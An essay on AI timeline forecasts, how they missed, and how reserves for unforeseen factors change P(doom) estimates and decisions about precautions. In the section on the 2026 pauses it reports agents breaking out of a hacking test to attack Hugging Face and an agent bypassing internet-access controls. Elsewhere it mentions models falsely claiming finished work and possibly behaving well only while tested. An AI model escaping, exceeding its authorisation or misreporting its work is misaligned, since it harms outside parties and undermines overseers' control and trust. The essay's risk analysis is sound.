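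*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. It tells a single detailed story, so nobody should expect every part to come true, but its dates were a real forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. The writers' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), concludes that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

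Individual results varied considerably around the 65% average. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story and its valuation several months behind. The 65% is also an average of category averages, and counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Growth in time horizons was on pace compared with the model behind the forecast, but a third too slow compared with the published graph, which contained an error.

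One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The story had the best model solving 85% of them by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%, just short of the forecast.

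*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In its scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. In a later Anthropic survey of its technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed, but that speeds up research by much less. If coding is half the work and AI halves the time it takes, the whole job takes three-quarters of the time, a speed-up of only 1.33. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 still reported no sustained doubling in the pace of research. The forecast could still come true by December, but only with a sharp acceleration.

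Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance.

A later forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, may not be another sign of slow progress. For much of 2025 the site's median date for "weakly general AI" was in 2027, and by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. A median date for something that hasn't happened tends to move later even if nobody has learned anything new. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the median is always about 23 months away, so after a year without the event the median date will be a year later. The Metaculus median moved by roughly a year over roughly a year, as one would expect if forecasters had seen nothing to change their minds. The question also requires one system to pass several specific tests, including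 learning an old Atari game from limited play, and someone has to run them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also moved their expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland moved his date earlier by a similar amount, and a later update from the project moved the dates slightly earlier again. Anyone who had treated the slow progress of 2025 as a trend would have had to reverse that view within a few months.

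### What the forecasters had overlooked

A missed forecast is a reason to hold back probability for unforeseen factors only if an unforeseen factor caused the miss. The largest miss on record probably wasn't caused by one. In 2020 Cotra estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train AI that could transform the economy. She assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computing needed, with efficiency improving by about 30% a year. The real figure was about 200%, according to a later review by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient, and 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. She had taken her figure mainly from a study of an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. But her estimate did include algorithmic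 progress, and she had said it was the number she was least sure of.

| Forecast | Outcome | Direction | Likely reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: algorithms improve about 30% a year | About 200% a year | Faster | Listed, but set too low |
| Tournament, 2022: 2.3% or 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Faster | Models trained to reason at length; arguably unlisted |
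| METR's trend, March 2025: about 145 minutes by November | 320 minutes | Faster | Listed; METR had noted a possible acceleration |
| Survey, early 2025: $16 billion in revenue | $30.4 billion | Faster | Listed, but growth set too low |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Slower | Partly faulty problems; unlisted |
| *AI 2027*: AI speeds up research | Well behind by the end of 2025 | Slower | Starting estimate too high |
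| Expert panel, late 2025: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 33% almost at once | Faster | Listed, but set too low; few problems |
| Metaculus, 2025: "weakly general AI" in 2027 | Now August 2028 | Later | Mostly the passing of time |

The Olympiad result is the best candidate for a surprise caused by an unlisted factor. The systems that won gold were of a new type, which companies train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024. Nobody had built such a system at scale when the tournament took place, though a forecaster who had listed "better training methods" would have covered it. The acceleration that METR measured is a weaker candidate. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) notes that METR's original report had already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based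 on only six models.

Most of these misses therefore resemble Ehrlich's, in that the forecasters identified the right factor but misjudged its strength. The forecasters did overlook faulty test problems, but those affected how the technology was measured, not the technology itself.

### Capability and danger

Someone who gives a 74% chance that AI eventually causes a catastrophe has no reason to raise the figure just because AI is arriving sooner, unless she thinks the faster pace will leave people too little time to prepare. Speed matters more for an estimate with a date, such as the chance of catastrophe by 2035.

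Skill at predicting AI progress is also a poor guide to who is right about the danger. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' short-term accuracy with their long-term estimates of risks to humanity, including the risk from AI, the correlations were all close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

Forecasts of harm have missed in both directions. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years as remarkably accurate, but AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy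 about three years before he expected, and the rise in AI-written propaganda he predicted did not appear.

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2022, is a better test of the pessimists. It gives 43 reasons why building artificial general intelligence would probably kill everyone. A week later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted about half of them and disputed most of the rest. Few of the 43 include a date, but several have implications for current systems.

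Some things have been easier than Yudkowsky's list suggested. He expected many problems to arrive with a sudden leap in ability, but so far each model has been a moderate improvement on the last. He argued that an AI system would naturally resist correction, but today's agents usually accept new instructions mid-task. Christiano predicted that companies would train AI on many short tasks and that people would work alongside it, which describes well how software engineers now use it. Training a leading model has also become far more expensive, so governments could more easily police it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by powerful actors would only delay the problem, because weaker ones would eventually be able to build the same thing, but he now campaigns for an international treaty.

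His defenders reply that other things have turned out as badly as he feared, or worse. Models often aim to look successful rather than to succeed, for instance by claiming to have finished work that they haven't. Companies check for hidden goals partly by showing that a model isn't capable of hiding them, and this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, so it improves models more at writing software than at the open-ended research that safety needs. Some researchers dispute this last point because AI systems have already produced good results on safety problems with clear measures of success, but they accept that the hardest questions have no such measure.

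Gradual progress may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because danger could stay near zero through a long series of models and then rise quickly once one of them can recognise a test and behave well until it ends. One model could have this ability while another, only slightly less capable in general, lacks it. On this view, both optimists and pessimists should have expected the calm record so far, so it is weak evidence for either side.

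Yudkowsky says that his list concerns systems more powerful than today's, and that one can know where a rocket will land without predicting its path. This is a fair reply to the claim that he has been refuted, but it also means that fast progress doesn't count in his favor. He did better than Christiano on the one question here where they gave competing numbers, giving AI at least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 when Christiano gave 8%.

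### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

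On 20 September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around controls on its internet access. The company stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had meanwhile called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed.

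This would have surprised El Louadi, whose *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) blamed "deep structural forces" for the repeated failure of calls for moratoriums. Within a year, the two companies had stopped some of their own most valuable work. But many people had named this blocker, so it isn't an unlisted one. Cappelen and colleagues devote one of their four survival stories to a ban. *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which the leading company slows down after finding evidence that its AI is working against it. Yudkowsky's 2022 list mentions a joint halt too.

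The pauses are also too partial and temporary to count as a shared blocker. OpenAI says it will resume training once it is confident in new safeguards. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has suggested an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September deals with internal controls and outside auditors, and nobody can enforce it in court.

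The pauses can make a stronger version more believable. If the events of 2026 persuade a forecaster to raise the probability of the listed blocker in the five-route example from 20% to 25%, her estimate falls from 74% to 69%. But the companies paused because agents attacked outsiders without instructions, and she has to count that as evidence that some routes are more likely than she thought. If she also raises the probability of each route from 40% to 45%, her estimate goes back up to 71%.

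### What the tally does to r and s

None of the forecasts in the table predicted a catastrophe, so the tally contains no cases from which to estimate how often an unlisted factor prevents one (r) or causes one (s). The five surprises on the fast side and two or three on the slow side therefore don't show that s is twice r.

The tally does bear on the fallback. The earlier example put the fallback at 48% by multiplying an 80% chance that someone still builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity by a 60% chance that catastrophe follows. Repeated surprise at the speed of progress might justify raising the 80% to 90%, which raises the fallback to 54%. If there is a 20% chance that something unlisted decides the outcome, the higher fallback raises the corrected estimate from 69% to 70%.

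Even that small step is doubtful. Most of the surprises where AI progressed faster than forecast come from a few companies using similar methods, so one change in how they train models could account for several of them, as with the Castle bombs. Forecasters also tend to ask about tests that AI is just starting to pass, where scores rise fastest. The direction of the surprise also depends on who made the forecast. The superforecasters predicted Olympiad gold too late, while *AI 2027* forecast faster progress on research than occurred.

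That makes a forecaster's own record more useful than the overall tally. For example, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Someone who shares that view and has been surprised by each new model has a reason to raise the 80%. Someone who predicted faster progress than occurred, as *AI 2027* did, has a reason to lower it. Lowering it to 70% would reduce the corrected estimate from 69% to 67%.

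## What published AI risk estimates leave for the unlisted, and what a reserve changes in a decision

Before taking a reserve out of someone else's estimate, a reader needs to know how much the author has already held back. Most people who publish a P(doom) don't say. Nate Soares, Joseph Carlsmith, Toby Ord and Liam Robins all discussed it, but they treated the factors they couldn't name very differently. The first three wrote between 2020 and 2022, so their numbers show what they thought then.

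### Four estimates and their gaps

Soares, who posts as So8res, has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He reached this figure by listing things that all have to go right. For example, a leading organisation needs enough time to make its system safe before rivals catch up, researchers have to spot every lethal problem in advance, and nobody can leak the technology. He left out misuse because he thought people who could do all this would probably handle it.

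Soares accepted that his items are correlated. If humanity turned out to be far more competent about AI than it was about COVID, which he thought unlikely, most of the items would go well together, so adding items can't push the chance of survival below the chance of such competence. He also left "some chance" that his whole model was badly wrong, and a tiny chance that humanity would clear every hurdle anyway. Together, these three possibilities get less than 10%.

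That limits how much doubt he could have had about his model. Let q be the chance that the model is wrong and f the fallback probability, meaning the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong. Even if the model made catastrophe certain, the chance of survival would be at least q × (1 − f). For the estimate to stay above 90%, q must be below 10% / (1 − f), which is about 11% if f is 10% and 25% if f is 60%. So someone who allows a 20% chance of a decisive mistake can say "over 90%" only if they already think catastrophe is more likely than not without the argument.

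Twelve hours after Soares posted the list, the blogger titotal commented that it assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but didn't state this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and that machines could go far beyond it. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is a reason to give the premise a high probability, though Go is a bounded game. Giving it 90% would lower an estimate of 92% to 83%, unless Soares had already allowed for it in his head.

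Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' intentions would permanently disempower almost all of humanity by 2070, and that this would destroy most of what humanity's future could be worth. He multiplied six conditions, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Probability |
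|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that plan and understand power, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
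| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called it a lower bound, because AI systems could take power without all six conditions holding. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he called "especially unprincipled". In the two-sided formula, that is a one or two per cent chance that an unlisted accelerant causes a catastrophe.

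Carlsmith also saw reasons for a lower estimate, because predictions as specific as his tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered, and because most of the people he talked to about AI were unusually worried about it. He tried to build these doubts "hazily" into the six probabilities. A critic who takes another 15% off his total for unforeseen blockers may be counting the same doubts twice, though nobody can tell how much Carlsmith had already allowed for them.

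In May 2022 Joseph Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the six conditions. The increase was larger than his allowance for cases outside the model. When he tried low and high values for each condition, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith lists conditions that must all hold for catastrophe, so his estimate counts any route to disaster he missed as survival. Omissions have the opposite effect in Soares's estimate, which lists things that must all go well for survival and so counts any route to safety he missed as ruin. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asked how to avoid a catastrophe when he should have asked how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this might bias readers towards low numbers. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk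 from power-seeking AI* added that a narrow definition of the danger leaves other dangers out of the estimate and can give readers a false sense of security. Some pessimists go further than Soares and treat everything unlisted as adding to the danger. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, for example, argues that once AI is superhuman, people would have to patch every loophole or "unknown" that could lead to catastrophe.

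The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped develop the formula for flawed arguments, estimated the risk from unforeseen dangers separately. His book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from various causes over the next hundred years. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values, 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" dangers of human origin, 1 in 50 for a group of others, including nanotechnology and lasting dystopia, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The unforeseen dangers make up about a fifth of his total of 1 in 6. Ord thought each number could easily be three times too high or too low.

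Ord's reserve covers dangers to humanity in general and is separate from his 1 in 10 estimate for AI. It doesn't show how much of the 1 in 10 comes from AI scenarios he couldn't describe. MichaelA couldn't work out whether the 1 in 10 includes misuse of obedient systems or covers only systems that seize control. A table of dangers also has no line for unforeseen factors that might prevent a catastrophe, so any allowance for them must be part of the individual estimates.

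In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) recalls that a year earlier he had reduced his estimate of the chance of doom from about 37.5% to 3.38%. He got the higher figure by giving probabilities to eleven claims made against the case for doom, such as that keeping superhuman AI under control is a tractable problem, and combining them. That figure seemed far too high to him, so he lowered it to allow for biases and for factors the model didn't capture well.

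Robins's cut from 37.5% to 3.38% divides the odds by about 17, while the record of failed doom forecasts supports dividing them by between two and four. The cut would be a 91% reserve if it were all for unlisted blockers, but Robins was also correcting for bias. He seems to have disliked the answer first and chosen the discounts afterwards. His dislike may have reflected something true that the model lacked. Readers can't check that, though they can dispute any of the eleven claims. By August 2026 he had changed his mind about some of those claims, which helped to raise his figure to 17.42%.

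### Reporting the model or the belief

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2023 that people who disagree about AI risk estimates are often reporting different things. Some report what their model of AI implies, while others report what they believe after allowing for gaps in the model, including the chance that they are asking the wrong questions. He calls the second practice "Knightian norms", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can calculate from uncertainties they can't.

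In Ngo's example, someone who has thought hard about AI sees "vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". Depending on how much she allows for gaps in her thinking, she might be justified in saying 10%, 50% or 90%. If she says 90%, a listener who makes large allowances will hear a claim to predict the future better than anyone can, and they will argue about that claim. Describing the paths would let them argue about AI instead. Robins's two numbers for 2025 illustrate the difference, because 37.5% is about eleven claims and 3.38% is about his confidence in them.

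Ngo also suggests splitting an estimate into three shares, for true, false and unknown. He warns that people quietly add the unknown share to "false". In the example of the five routes, with a 20% listed blocker and 15% held back, the shares are 63% for catastrophe, 22% for no catastrophe and 15% unknown. Reporting only the 63% counts the whole unknown share as safety. Counting all of it as catastrophe would give 78%, and applying a fallback chance of catastrophe between 10% and 60% to it gives 64% to 72%.

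Treating the unknown share as probability of no catastrophe is a bigger mistake when that share is large. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to catastrophe, 20% to no catastrophe and 50% to unknown. A listener who hears only "30%" will conclude that the forecaster expects things to go well, although she gave catastrophe a higher probability than no catastrophe.

Some of Ngo's readers doubted that better reporting would resolve much of the disagreement. One pointed out that Tyler Cowen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone should reason about AI this way, and would still disagree if Yudkowsky said "at least 10%". Ngo granted that people disagree deeply about unquantifiable uncertainty, but didn't know how much this would matter once they discussed the details.

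Another reader proposed that forecasters say what would show that their model had failed. A forecaster might say her estimate assumes that AI systems can do research at a tenth of human efficiency and that companies will keep taking the risks they take now. Stating these assumptions gives people a way to notice when an unforeseen factor has arrived, though it won't reveal that factor in advance.

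### A precaution with a 5% threshold

A reserve changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the point where a different choice becomes better. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost 20. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1/20, or 5%.

Allowing for both the listed and the unlisted blocker lowers the five-route estimate from 92% to 63%. The decision stays the same, because both estimates are far above the 5% threshold. A reserve for unforeseen blockers would have to be about 95% to bring the 92% estimate below that threshold by itself.

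Someone who starts at 2% won't take the precaution, and a reserve for blockers alone only confirms her choice. Adding accelerants can reverse it:

| Starting estimate | Chance that something unlisted decides | Fallback | Corrected estimate | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 20% | 10% | 76% | Yes |
| 2% | 20% | 10% | 3.6% | No |
| 2% | 20% | 60% | 13.6% | Yes |
| 2% | 5% | 60% | 4.9% | No |

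If an optimist sees a 20% chance of a decisive omission, her choice switches to taking the precaution once the fallback passes 17%. If she sees a 5% chance, she still refuses the precaution at any fallback from 10% to 60%. So she can refuse it consistently, but she has to defend either her claim to have considered a long list of factors or a low fallback.

The table assumes that the precaution would also stop unlisted dangers, but many precautions wouldn't. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for a terrorist to use AI to build a pathogen, but does nothing about dangers unrelated to biology. For such a precaution, an unlisted accelerant is irrelevant but an unlisted blocker still lowers the estimate, so the 2% falls to about 1.6% and the case for the precaution weakens slightly.

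Robins's two estimates for 2025 fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The precaution is worth taking at his model's 37.5% but not at his adjusted 3.38%, and it is worth taking again at the 17.42% he reached a year later. The allowance decided the matter in 2025, and it was the part of his reasoning that is hardest to examine. If the precaution cost only a thousandth of the loss, the threshold would be 0.1% and all three estimates would justify it.

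Some people think the estimates are too poor to use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts, while accepting that there are "unknown unknowns". Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% supports this view for a precaution with a 5% threshold, since his inputs could justify either choice. It supports the view much less for a precaution with a 0.1% threshold, because his whole range is above that. A government that ignores the estimates still has to choose, and if it turns down the precaution with the 5% threshold, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe were below 5%.

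### Drastic measures and choices between dangers

When a measure gives up large benefits, it is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is high, so a reserve can reverse a pessimist's conclusion. Suppose a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would give up benefits worth 14 units to prevent a loss of 20. The ban is worth it if the probability of catastrophe is above 70%. A forecaster at 92% supports it, while one who agrees about every route to catastrophe but holds back a reserve, and so arrives at 63%, opposes it.

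A measure that people can't undo needs more caution still, because an unlisted blocker may turn up too late to help. If the United States had stopped sending food to India in 1968, the record harvests that followed would have come too late for many people. But building a superhuman AI system may be just as hard to undo, so irreversibility is a reason to choose whichever option leaves more choices open, not a reason for or against caution about AI in general. A pause that governments can lift usually leaves more choices open than a permanent ban or a race to build such systems.

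A reserve can also change which of two dangers someone chooses to spend money on. Cutting both estimates by the same proportion keeps their ranking the same, but the ranking can change if she understands one danger better than the other and so cuts the estimates by different proportions. To illustrate with Ord's old figures, suppose a budget could remove either a twentieth of the 1 in 10 risk from AI or a seventh of the 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics. Spending on AI would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, and spending on pandemics about 0.48. If she lowers only the AI estimate by 20% to allow for unlisted blockers, spending on AI would remove 0.4 points, and pandemics would be the better use of the money.

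titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives a reason to cut poorly understood dangers even harder. If people rank many uncertain estimates, the one at the top is likely to be there partly because somebody overestimated it. A danger with a true probability of 0.25% may look like 2% and outrank one that is really 1%. This is the "optimizer's curse", and it rewards whichever danger has the largest errors.

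To see how bad the problem might be, titotal simulated an evaluator who looked at 100 threats. Very small threats were common and large ones rare, and the evaluator's guesses were within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. In the median run, the evaluator overestimated the threat it ranked highest by a factor of about 60,000, putting its probability at around 1 in 100 when it was really around 1 in a million.

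The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size comes mostly from the assumptions. The simulation starts by assuming that nearly every threat is tiny, which amounts to choosing an extremely low fallback, and then makes the evidence so noisy that it can hardly change the answer. titotal admits that the case for this starting distribution isn't strong, and that the result could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction. Someone who thinks AI systems more capable than people differ in kind from most threats on such a list won't start from that distribution.

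### The value of finding out

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts as bgarfinkel, draws nearly the opposite practical lesson from the same observation. He notices that people who study existential risks worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a danger might reasonably give it about a 10% chance of ending in disaster, and expect a 90% chance that clearer evidence would make her less worried. Researchers already have much of that evidence for climate change, from good models and a historical record, but for misaligned AI they have had to rely on loose analogies and abstract arguments.

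A clearer understanding of the risk would therefore probably make people less worried about AI, but they can't yet rule out a small chance that it would make them much more worried. Garfinkel concludes that it is coherent to give AI more attention than other dangers now, while expecting that the effort will probably look misguided later.

The precaution with a 5% threshold shows why. Suppose a forecaster is at 4%, so she doesn't take it, and her expected loss is 0.8 units (4% of 20). A study has a 90% chance of lowering her estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 31%, which averages out at 4%. If she waits for the study, she will take the precaution only if her estimate rises. Her expected loss, including the cost of the precaution, is then 0.28 units. The study is therefore worth about half a unit, or half the cost of the precaution, even though it will most likely lower her estimate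 and leave her decision unchanged.

The same study would be worthless to someone whose estimate is 92% if the strongest evidence it could find against her view would lower that estimate only to 63%, because she would take the precaution either way. It would also be worthless if the catastrophe might come before the results, or if the precaution works only when people start early. Waiting for information makes sense for someone who is near the threshold for acting and has time. A reserve matters here because it is a reason to expect large changes of mind. A forecaster who is sure her list is complete will see little reason to fund a study that looks for factors outside it.

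### Preparing for what nobody has named

Ngo thinks the allowance for unlisted factors often makes little or no difference to what people should do, because the best strategy is usually the one their models support. People can't design safeguards against dangers, or fund research into rescues, that they can't describe. He makes an exception for people who believe their models miss a great deal, who he thinks should spend much more effort preparing for the unexpected.

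Ord's figures suggest that the exception could cover a lot of cases. He rated unforeseen dangers about 33 times as risky as climate change. MichaelA inferred that, if this is roughly right, people choosing careers or making donations should perhaps shift from nuclear security and climate change towards work that helps with any danger, such as improving how institutions make decisions. He added an important qualification, that the size of a danger doesn't show how much anyone can do about it. When Ord reviewed how the risks had changed in *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after *The Precipice* came out, he picked climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. There is plenty of news about those four, but almost nothing to report about a danger nobody has identified.

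Whether general preparation beats a targeted safeguard depends on how much weaker it is. Suppose the listed routes carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a targeted safeguard would remove a quarter of that, or 2.5 percentage points. For the same money, a general measure would remove a fifth of the danger from any source. If the list is complete, that is 2 points, so the targeted safeguard is better. If unlisted factors add more than 2.5 points of risk, the general measure is better. With 4 added points, for example, it removes 2.8.

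Those effects are invented, but the comparison shows where Ngo is right. If the list of dangers is complete, a reserve for blockers can't make the general measure better than the targeted one, because it shrinks the benefit of both by the same proportion. Only an allowance for accelerants can make the general measure better. Several general measures for AI already exist in some form. Companies can monitor what their systems do, report incidents to outsiders, and keep the ability to stop a training run, which OpenAI used in September 2026. Engineers can stop a run without first understanding what the system was trying to do.
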